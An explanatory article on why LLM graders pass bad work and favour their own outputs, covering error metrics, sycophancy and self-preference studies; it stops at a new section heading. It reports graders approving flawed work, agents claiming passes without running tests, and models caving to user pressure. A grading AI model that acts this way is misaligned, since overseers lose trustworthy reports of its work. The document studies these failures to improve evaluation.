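# Why LLM graders approve their own outputs, and what adversarial grading and human calibration can correct

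## LLM graders and how their mistakes are counted

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that marks a piece of work. The work usually comes from another language model, called the producer, and sometimes from the grader itself. Research papers also call graders "judges", "validators", "evaluators" or "autograders". Developers use them to compare models, to decide whether an automated job is finished, and to supply the reward used to train new models. In each case the grader stands in for a careful person, and a common complaint is that graders are lenient, meaning that they systematically lean towards passing or overrating work. The most familiar way of counting a grader's mistakes can make a very lenient one look reliable.

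### What a grader receives and returns

A grader needs the task, the work and some criteria. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a typical prompt. The grading instruction and the scale, with a description of each possible score, stay the same throughout a test, while the question and response change with every item. Some designs add a reference answer that the grader can compare with the work.

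An LLM grader returns a score, a pass/fail verdict or a preference between two pieces of work, often with a written explanation. Preferences are easy to collect but limited. Dev and colleagues point out that there may be no second response to compare, or the user may need to know how good a response is. A grader can correctly prefer one program to another even when both are broken. Leniency is therefore mostly a problem for scores and pass/fail verdicts, and setting a pass mark turns a score into a verdict.

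Work that an ordinary program can check doesn't need a language model to grade it. If the task is to repair some code, for example, the developer can run the tests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible. But they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form, and they can't measure some qualities. In one of the guide's examples, a customer-service agent handles a refund. A program can check whether the refund went through and count the turns in the conversation, but a person or a language model has to judge whether the agent explained the outcome clearly.

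Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its overlap with a reference text, often miss differences in meaning. Human experts do better, but they are slow and expensive. In a small pilot by Dev and colleagues, the best LLM grader was about as accurate as human markers without specialist training, and sometimes more so, at less than a thousandth of the cost, which is a strong economic argument for using LLM graders in place of non-experts.

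### Three uses

The oldest use of LLM graders is in benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. The grader marks each model's answers, and the model's score is the share that pass. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers use these scores directly when deciding which models to release.

Graders also approve work inside agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a job over many steps. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a setup in which a developer writes a rubric (a list of criteria with scoring instructions) and a grader checks the agent's product against it. The grader works in a separate context window so that the agent's own choices do not influence the verdict. It reports which criteria passed and which failed, and the agent uses that feedback in its next attempt. A command in Claude Code, Anthropic's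 coding agent, works similarly but with a single completion condition. After each turn, a model checks whether the condition holds, and the agent continues if it does not. In both cases, a false pass ends the job before the fault is fixed.

The remaining use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses and training shifts it towards those that earn a higher reward. For open-ended tasks, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out, each query comes with a list of weighted criteria. The grader receives the query, the response and one criterion, and returns true or false. The reward is then

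reward = (sum of the weights of criteria marked true) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this makes training depend strongly on the grader's quality. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets only the last two. Its reward should be 0.5. If the grader wrongly marks the first criterion as met, the reward becomes 1.0, and training favours a response that fails the most important criterion.

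### The early evidence

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of LLM graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chat models, and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better answer from pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

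The results in mathematics were worse. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on ten questions. It could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but went wrong when shown a mistaken answer. Telling the model to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to six. Having it solve the problem in isolation, then adding that solution to the grading prompt as a reference, cut them to three. GPT-4 also gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, but the researchers had too little data to determine whether graders favour their own answers.

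Raw agreement, which Zheng and colleagues reported, is still a common way to vouch for a grader. A survey of medical applications, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found 13 studies that gave a rate of agreement with experts, ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. Whether 0.83 is a good result depends on how much of the graded work was bad, which the agreement rate doesn't show.

### Counting the mistakes

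Suppose that every piece of work is either good or bad, and that a more trustworthy source than the grader, usually a human expert, has settled which. (Experts make mistakes too, so even this "truth" deserves some caution.) A false pass is bad work that the grader passes. A false alarm is good work that it fails, and the term also covers a reported fault that does not exist. Two rates summarise the grader:

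True positive rate (TPR) = good work passed ÷ all good work

True negative rate (TNR) = bad work failed ÷ all bad work

The share of bad work that the grader wrongly passes is 1 − TNR, and the share of good work that it wrongly fails is 1 − TPR. A lenient grader has a high TPR and a low TNR. Each rate is calculated from only good work or only bad work, so neither changes merely because the proportion of bad work does. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does change with that proportion.

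Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, tries to repair raw agreement by subtracting what luck would produce:

κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected if the grader gave passes and fails at the same overall rates but without regard to the work. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

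### A worked example

Suppose 75 of 1,000 outputs (7.5%) are bad, and a grader has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. These rates are close to those that Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* when language models graded feedback on student programs. The grader passes 888 of the 925 good outputs and fails 37. It fails 19 of the 75 bad outputs and passes 56. It is right on 907 of the 1,000 outputs, an agreement of about 91%.

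Now for the luck. The truth is "good" for 92.5% of outputs and the grader passes 94.4% of them, so the two would coincide on "good" 0.925 × 0.944 = 87.3% of the time by chance. They would coincide on "bad" another 0.075 × 0.056 = 0.4% of the time. C is therefore about 0.878, and

κ = (0.907 − 0.878) ÷ (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.24

The grader is right nine times in ten, yet it passes three quarters of the bad outputs. A grader that passed all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be right more often, 92.5% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

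Only 6% of the work the grader passes is bad, because the producer gets few of these tasks wrong, so the grader's mistakes are easy to overlook. On a harder set of tasks, where the producer gets 40% wrong, a larger share of the work the same grader passes would be bad.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 7.5% bad | 40% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good work passed | 888 of 925 | 576 of 600 |
| False alarms | 37 | 24 |
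| Bad work failed | 19 of 75 | 100 of 400 |
| False passes | 56 | 300 |
| Agreement with the truth | 91% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bad work as a share of everything passed | 6% | 34% |

The grader is equally lenient in both columns, with the same TPR and TNR, but about a third of the work it approves in the right-hand column is bad. Its leniency barely lowers overall accuracy when bad work is rare, so a team that had checked its grader only on easy tasks would not have noticed the problem.

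Kappa is 0.24 in both columns by coincidence. For this grader it would be 0.27 if a fifth of the outputs were bad, and 0.08 if one in a hundred were. Collot and colleagues object to kappa because, when one class is rare, the correction for chance can pull the figure towards zero even for a grader that handles the rare class well. They prefer Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, or balanced accuracy, which is the average of TPR and TNR. These two measures rank graders identically, and neither depends on the proportion of bad outputs. The grader in the example has a J of 0.21 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.6, while blind guessing would give 0 and 0.5.

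J also has a direct meaning for benchmarks. The share of work that a grader passes is

share passed = TPR × share good + (1 − TNR) × share bad

and it follows that the grader shrinks any true difference between two producers by a factor of J. Suppose the two columns of the table belong to two different models. One gets 92.5% of its work right and the other 60%, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. The grader reports 94.4% and 87.6%, a gap of less than seven. Someone choosing between the models on price might well take the worse one.

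The choice of measure can also decide which grader a team adopts. Collot and colleagues give an example from their work at Meta, with 1,000 responses of which 83 broke a safety rule. One grader caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. A second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second grader has higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, although it missed 36 violations and the first missed only 20. The first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75. But balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, and a team that loses an hour to every false alarm might reasonably prefer the second grader. Reporting TPR and TNR separately lets each team decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

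Measurements on recent models show the same gap between raw and corrected figures. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders, including models released in early 2026. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with labels for objective correctness, Llama 3.3 70B matched the label 66% of the time with a kappa of 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96% and 0.88. The study's most striking result is a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between agreement and kappa on the questions from 2023. This gap overstates the effect of correcting for chance, because the agreement figure leaves out ties, whereas the kappa calculation appears to include them. With three equally likely labels, correcting for chance would lower an agreement of 0.85 to about 0.77, but the study reports values near 0.5, so much of the drop must have another cause.

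### Leniency, self-favour and the missing check

A low TNR means that the grader approves bad work, but it doesn't show why. There are at least three possible reasons, and people often fail to distinguish them.

Leniency in the strict sense applies equally to all work. If the grader in the worked example passes three quarters of the bad outputs from every producer, including itself, it grades poorly but impartially.

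A grader favours its own work when it judges that work more leniently than other work of equal quality. A grader that catches 90% of the faults in other models' work but only 70% of the faults in its own is fairly strict and still biased. This bias takes two forms. Self-preference means rating one's own outputs above others of equal quality. Self-attribution bias, which *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) defines and measures, means rating the same piece of work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the grader's own earlier action. To detect either form, a researcher has to hold the quality of the work fixed and vary who made it, or who seems to have made it. A single TNR calculated across the grader's own work and other models' work cannot separate this bias from general leniency.

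When an agent reports a pass without running the test that would support it, the failure differs from biased grading, because the agent may not have made any judgement that could be biased. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in its analysis of failed submissions by coding agents. In 15 cases (6.0%), the agent tested its program, then changed it and submitted the new version without testing it again. In other cases, the agent ran tests that passed but were too narrow, and one such program failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

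The three faults also occur together. An engineer at Anthropic, describing a system of agents that builds applications, reported in March 2026 that agents praised their own mediocre work, and that a separate evaluator was still inclined to be generous and tended to test superficially. An investigator can detect leniency by tallying verdicts, and self-favour by comparing verdicts across producers. But a pass after a thorough test and a pass after no test look the same in any tally, so to find a missing check the investigator has to read the record of what the agent ran.

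## How often graders pass bad work, and why they lean towards approval

The grader in the worked example, which passes three quarters of the bad outputs, is typical of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested in October 2025. Newer models do far better on some tasks but still pass a large share of the bad outputs on others. The usual explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever it is answering at the expense of accuracy, but this fits only part of the evidence.

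### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. For each program, the models also received the assignment and its test cases, and were asked for a corrected version and comments on particular lines. Each model then marked the comments of all 14, including its own, as valid or invalid.

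Human experts labelled comments from six producers, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They counted a comment as valid if it identified a real mistake, suggested an improvement or merely explained the code, and as invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that did not exist. By this fairly generous standard, 453 of 5,973 comments were invalid.

Most of the graders had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest, with the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%). It was also better at telling good outputs from bad than the grader in the worked example, with a Youden's J of 0.37 against 0.21. On that example's 1,000 outputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 40 of the bad ones instead of 19, but it would also wrongly reject about 150 good ones instead of 37.

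The graders also tended to make the same mistakes. Roughly a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 (the paper gives both 26% and 29%). If each grader had independently missed 75% of the invalid comments, fewer than 2% would have got past all 14. Some invalid comments evidently get past almost any model, which limits how many a vote among the graders can catch.

These results come from one demanding task, in which a grader has to work out what the student intended, why the program fails, whether the correction works and whether the comment matches it. Newer models have since replaced all 14. The prompt may also have encouraged approval, because it described the comments as a teaching assistant's work and its one worked example showed a comment that deserved the verdict "valid". But it also included a warning that the comments might be invalid and an instruction to give an analysis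 before each verdict.

### Newer models and other tasks

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same lean towards approval when it tested 27 models as graders of computer-use agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Each grader read a record of the agent's actions and stated reasoning, along with the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent had failed in 57% of the runs.

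Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.1% of the successful runs and caught 88.9% of the failures, far from the 2025 figures. Many other graders were still lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.5% of the successful runs but caught only 80.3% of the failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, passed 99.8% and caught 46.3%. A few graders erred towards rejection, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which passed 80.9% of the successful runs and caught 87.2% of the failures. Across all the graders, false passes outnumbered false alarms by three to one, partly because the runs included more failures than successes. Adjusted for that mix, the ratio is a little over two to one.

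Sun and colleagues also selected 284 hard runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. About 70% were failures, and their records often read like those of completed tasks. On this subset, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to about 70% on both rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 45.5% of the failures and Qwen3-VL-30B 1.5%. Runs that had misled trained people are a worst case, but they are also the failures a developer most needs a grader to catch.

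Short programs produced almost the opposite result. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, a written requirement and one program at a time, which was either correct or contained a bug. When asked only for a verdict, the models passed 1.0% of the buggy programs and failed 3.7% of the correct ones. When also asked to explain and repair the program, they passed 0.8% and failed 5.9%.

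Farrag was repeating an experiment from Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which reported that asking for an explanation and a fix made graders reject many correct programs. Under that prompt, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs originally labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% for the models in the original study. Much of the remaining strictness came from wrong labels. One set of tests had never run, and 79 programs whose labels had passed a first check turned out to be faulty, so the graders that rejected them were right.

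However, the 1% rate of false passes may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects only in programs that a grader had rejected. A faulty program that all six models passed would still count as correct. The programs are also short and come from public benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that graders can be strict when reviewing designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each design has one version that passes a simulated test and one that fails, and the grader sees only one of them, along with the specification. According to Farrag's summary, 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. A pass from most of these graders is therefore much more reliable than a fail.

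| Task | Grader | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on student programs | Most of 14 models, 2025 or earlier | above 96% | below 25% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| Computer-use runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% |
| Hard computer-use runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| | Qwen3-VL-30B | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| Short programs, verdict only | Average of six current models | 96.3% | 99.0% |
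| Chip designs | 12 current models | 41–98% | at least 96.5% for 11 of them |

The tasks on which current graders catch nearly every fault have exact requirements, and the faults are in the text that the grader reads. A failed computer-use run may leave much less evidence for the grader, since an agent's report that it has saved a file looks the same whether or not the file exists. A team therefore can't assume that a TNR measured on one kind of work will hold for another.

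The prompt also affects how strongly graders lean towards approval. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models mark answers to 600 very difficult exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the errors were false passes. With detailed instructions and more examples, this fell to 52.4%, but accuracy hardly changed, so the longer prompt mostly replaced false passes with false failures. The choice of model mattered even more. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false passes, whatever the prompt.

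The high accuracy may be overstated. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings agreed, which happened for 553 of the 600 answers. A mistake that nearly every grader made would therefore count as a correct verdict. Such shared mistakes were common among the graders of student feedback, though they should be rarer when the grader has the right answer for comparison.

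Other recent results mostly point towards leniency. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, 60–65% of the three best graders' errors were wrong answers they accepted. *UDHRBench* (2026) asked graders whether responses respected human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while another grader did the reverse. Fanar missed at least 14 violations for every acceptable response it flagged, but adding examples to the prompt cut the ratio to about five to one.

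### When a grader describes a fault and approves it

A grader can pass bad work because it overlooks a fault, or because it describes the fault but counts it as a merit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports three lenient verdicts from a system that rated code from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with human experts' ratings.

One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually make it crash. The grader praised its conventional style and gave it 4 for robustness, while the expert gave it 1. Another program, part of a user interface, subscribed to events and never cancelled the subscriptions, so it used more and more memory and kept responding to events for screens that no longer existed. The grader gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2. The remaining program was a library that had login details for live systems written into its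 code and silently discarded every error that arose while reading data. The grader gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive.

Defensive programming means writing code that handles unexpected input safely. Code that catches an error and discards it looks similar, but the program continues with missing or corrupt data and nobody learns about the error. The grader praised these lines, so it can't have overlooked them. Wahi calls this misvaluation and distinguishes it from inattention. Telling a grader to look more carefully won't help if it has already seen the fault and counts it as a strength.

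Other results fit this diagnosis. Wahi rewrote the scoring instructions to discourage leniency and capped the score for programs with memory leaks, but agreement with the reference scores did not improve. Asking for reasons before the score did help. Sun and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved the weakest grader they tried by a few points and the strongest by almost nothing. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the amount of reasoning affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

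However, only the library example clearly shows misvaluation. Wahi doesn't report that the grader commented on the unreleased memory, the open subscriptions or the exposed login details, so the grader may have missed those faults. All the examples also come from one family of models, and three chosen cases can't show how often the problem occurs.

A grader may also report a fault correctly without any effect on the verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its grader scored test conversations on three criteria (the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation) and could add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes. By a rough keyword count, 114 of these concerned the shopping cart or the step at which the customer confirms the order. None of the three criteria covered such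 faults, and the grader filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The developers had based the final verdict on crashes and a few fixed checks, not on the grader's scores, so all 220 conversations passed and the verdicts did not show that the grader had noticed any faults.

Wahi's graders could also be far too strict. One contract contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month initial term with automatic renewal. The agent under test flagged the illegal term, but the grader failed it for not flagging the semicolon. In another case, the agent and a human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services contract. The agent explained that the contractor could not control the outcome, while the reviewer said the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The grader failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

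Whether they were too lenient or too strict, these graders gave too much weight to surface features, such as tidy style or a missing phrase, and too little to consequences. Raising the pass mark would catch some of the leaking programs, but it would not help the agent that failed over a semicolon.

### What preference training rewards

The most commonly proposed explanation for why so many graders err towards passing is the way developers train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses. Developers train a preference model to predict these choices, then train the chat model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If people sometimes choose a response because it agrees with them, the training will reward agreement.

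In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had already compared, had GPT-4 describe the pairs in terms of 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to favour truthful responses.

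The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It preferred a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error over the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the false response 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

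In another experiment, which was closer to grading, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants' comments on the same text were more favourable when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less favourable when the user claimed to dislike it.

The link between preference training and sycophancy is weaker than this suggests. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before it began. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of several responses, two of the three forms they measured became less common. Preference training probably contributes to sycophancy, but earlier stages of training must too.

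In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much a conversational setting affects a model's judgment. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, so that the original answer was right about half the time. In one condition, the user sent the conflicting answer and its reasoning as a follow-up. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers together and chose between them.

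On average, the models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it came from a user and 43.6% of the time when they saw both answers side by side. The gap was much wider for some models. Llama 3.3 70B gave up a correct answer in 80.3% of cases under pressure from a user, compared with 43.4% when it saw the answers side by side. Only GPT-4o mini changed its answer less often for a user. Even a blunt follow-up that merely stated the rival answer succeeded 84.5% of the time.

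### Leniency when nobody has stated a view

In most grading there is no such user, and nobody has claimed that the work is good, so it is doubtful whether "sycophancy" is the right word for leniency here. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and sorted the behaviours described into categories. Every category involves a user whose claims or opinions the model accepts, or whose abilities or feelings it flatters. The researchers also surveyed 106 experts, who nearly all considered sycophancy a significant problem but disagreed about which behaviours qualify.

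Sharma and colleagues showed that a claim of authorship is enough to change the feedback, and the categories include inflated praise for a user's own work. A grader might likewise treat whoever submits the work as an author hoping for praise, though this stretches the idea. It does not readily explain why the graders of student feedback were lenient, since their prompt attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and not to the user. Those graders may have deferred to the teaching assistant's authority, which would be a different bias.

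Kim and Khashabi's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the user matters. The side-by-side format made models less willing to adopt wrong answers, but also less willing to adopt right ones. If exactly half the original answers were correct, the share of correct final answers would be

share correct = ½ × (100% − correct answers abandoned) + ½ × wrong answers corrected

This gives an accuracy of about 60.6% in the conversation and 62.3% side by side. Removing the user changed how often the models gave way by 12.5 percentage points, but changed their accuracy by less than two. Sycophancy towards the user therefore explains only a small part of the errors in this experiment, although the experiment used questions on which models disagree, and these are probably harder than average.

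A general habit of saying yes would explain leniency even with no user involved. People have this habit when they answer surveys, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whether or not "no" meant disagreement, and showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. Survey questions are not grading tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that models have a general tendency to agree.

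A simpler explanation is that some mistakes are hard to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, including GPT-4o, mark one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The graders accepted a larger share of correct answers as the problems became easier. The share of wrong answers they rejected depended mainly on which model had produced them, and it fell substantially as that model became stronger. A capable model's wrong answer is more likely to be fluent and consistent, and a grader that finds nothing wrong with it will usually pass it, even without any tendency towards sycophancy.

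The earlier worked example applied one TNR to two producers of different quality, but this finding suggests that a grader's TNR may be lower for the better producer. A team that measures TNR on an old model's work may therefore overestimate how many of a new model's mistakes the grader will catch.

The agent's own account of its work may also mislead the grader. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning and actions from the record, leaving only the screenshots, the graders' accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Changing the selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. The researchers conclude that graders rely mainly on the agent's account and therefore accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success.

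The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The graders did worse without the text, so it must have helped them overall, but removing it took away the list of actions as well as the agent's claims. When the researchers removed only the reasoning and kept the actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points. A more direct test would leave the run unchanged and delete only the final claim of success. The explanation is still plausible, because many of the failures that graders missed in the hard runs ended with such a claim.

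In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition, one of the two answers was always the model's own, which may also have influenced its choice. When GPT-4.1's original answer was wrong, it chose the correct alternative over its own only 39.7% of the time, with no user pressing it either way. Perhaps it could not tell which argument was better, since it had already got the question wrong once. It may also have favoured its original answer because the reasoning was its own.

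## Why a model goes easier on work it produced itself

GPT-4.1 may have kept its wrong answers in Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side test because it could not detect the mistakes, or because the answers were its own. Researchers separate such causes by holding one factor fixed and varying another, and their experiments have identified three effects.

| Effect | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
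| Self-preference | The work, or its quality | Which model grades it, or which model wrote it |
| Self-attribution bias | The grader and the work | Whether the work appears as the grader's own earlier action or in a user's message |
| Self-correction blind spot | The model and the mistake | Whether the mistake appears in the model's own response or in a user's message |

The last two depend on how chat models read a conversation. The software labels each stretch of text as the user's turn or the model's, and the model processes those labels along with the words. A researcher can therefore insert a mistake the model never made into a turn labeled as the model's.

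### Recognition and familiar text

One of two early explanations for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could do this, and that the better a model was at it, the more strongly it favoured its own text, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

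Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that familiarity is enough. They measured it with perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a particular model. A model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of the logarithms of the N probabilities )

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model. Models write by picking tokens to which they give a high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them. Wataoka and colleagues found that graders rated low-perplexity text more highly than human raters did. If they are right, a grader can favour its own work without recognising it, and will also favour anyone else's work that has low perplexity for it.

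### Taking quality out of the comparison

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined this using questions with checkable answers. It found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference was correct. Models still sometimes picked their own wrong answers, mainly on questions they handled badly.

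That result suggests another explanation that doesn't involve self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may accept any answer with the same sort of mistake, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a grader prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference. With this baseline, 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

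Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, removed quality by subtraction. Suppose that a grader compares its own answer with a rival's. Let δ be the true gap in quality and b the grader's bias towards itself. The chance that it picks its own answer is

σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

A high win rate can come from a large δ, a large b or both. An unbiased grader would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ), so the researchers define the DBG score (the difference between the biased grader and a "gold" one) as

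DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice, the gold judgement is a vote among three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B, awarding itself 52.3% of wins when the gold judgement gave it 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so without the subtraction, Qwen's higher score for itself would look like favouritism.

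A grader can also get a high DBG score without favouring its own work. Chen and colleagues found that small models were far more biased than large ones, with scores of 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. But a small model that deserved to win 5% of its comparisons and picked winners at random would award itself about 50% and score about 45 points. Large scores for weak graders may therefore mostly reflect incompetence at grading.

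The score understates bias when one side nearly always wins. The reasoning model QwQ-32B picked itself as the winner in 93.0% of comparisons, while the gold judgement picked it in 92.4%, giving a score of 0.6. For a version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 53.8% and 49.0%, giving a score of 4.8. The second model looks eight times as biased, but QwQ had little room to inflate its win rate. Assuming the quality gap was the same in every comparison, solving for b gives roughly 0.09 for QwQ and 0.19 for the Qwen model, a factor of two. The gold judgement is also imperfect, since it matched human choices on only 74 of 100 test items.

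In this study's clearest result, a small Llama model's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and a larger Llama model's from 3.3 to 1.4, when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style. The grader, the questions and most of the content stayed the same, so wording probably accounts for part of the preference.

### Measurements on current models

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the need for a gold judgement by holding the answer fixed and changing the grader. They had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and with the producers' names hidden. The main measure is

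Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other graders − rank from the answer's own producer

All eight models ranked their own answers more favourably than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places, and largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. The published win rates imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other graders ranked them at about 4.7.

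A moderate bias score can reflect a strong preference if the model's answers already rank near the top. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 was close to the largest it could show, because the other graders ranked its answers at about 2.0 and no answer can rank above first.

The measured bias is slightly inflated, because a grader that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. If every grader promoted its own answer by b places, each of the other answers would drop by an average of b/7 places, and the measured bias would be b + b/7. A measured bias of 1.22 places would then correspond to a true promotion of about 1.07 places.

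The graders favored their own answers even when they weren't told who had written them. On a subset of 200 questions, showing the producers' names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the five grading criteria also made little difference. The study doesn't yet show whose ranking is right, because the doctors checking the answers have not finished. A model may use the same idea of a good medical answer when it writes and when it grades, which would lead it to rank its own answers highly even if it doesn't favor them for being its own.

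Image captions gave a similar result. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models describe 4,500 pictures and score the captions. All 12 favoured their own captions, even after the researchers adjusted the scores for how generous each grader was and how good each producer's captions were. Most of the models were small or old, but they included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

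Chae and colleagues found the opposite when models selected text instead of writing it. They gave ten models 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story, and asked them to choose the 20 most useful. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Although the selections contained none of the models' own wording, a simple program could identify which model had made each one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

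Seven of the ten graders scored their own selections higher on average. The researchers then adjusted for each grader's severity and the quality of each producer's selections, and excluded two graders that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each quality they rated to two neighbouring scores. The remaining graders preferred their own selections by an average of 0.003 points, though they still differed substantially in how they treated them.

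These experiments suggest that self-preference depends largely on wording. If it came simply from the grader and producer sharing the same taste, models might be expected to prefer their own selections too. But choosing useful story elements and scoring a finished set require different standards, so shared taste could still explain the medical results.

### Models that underrate themselves

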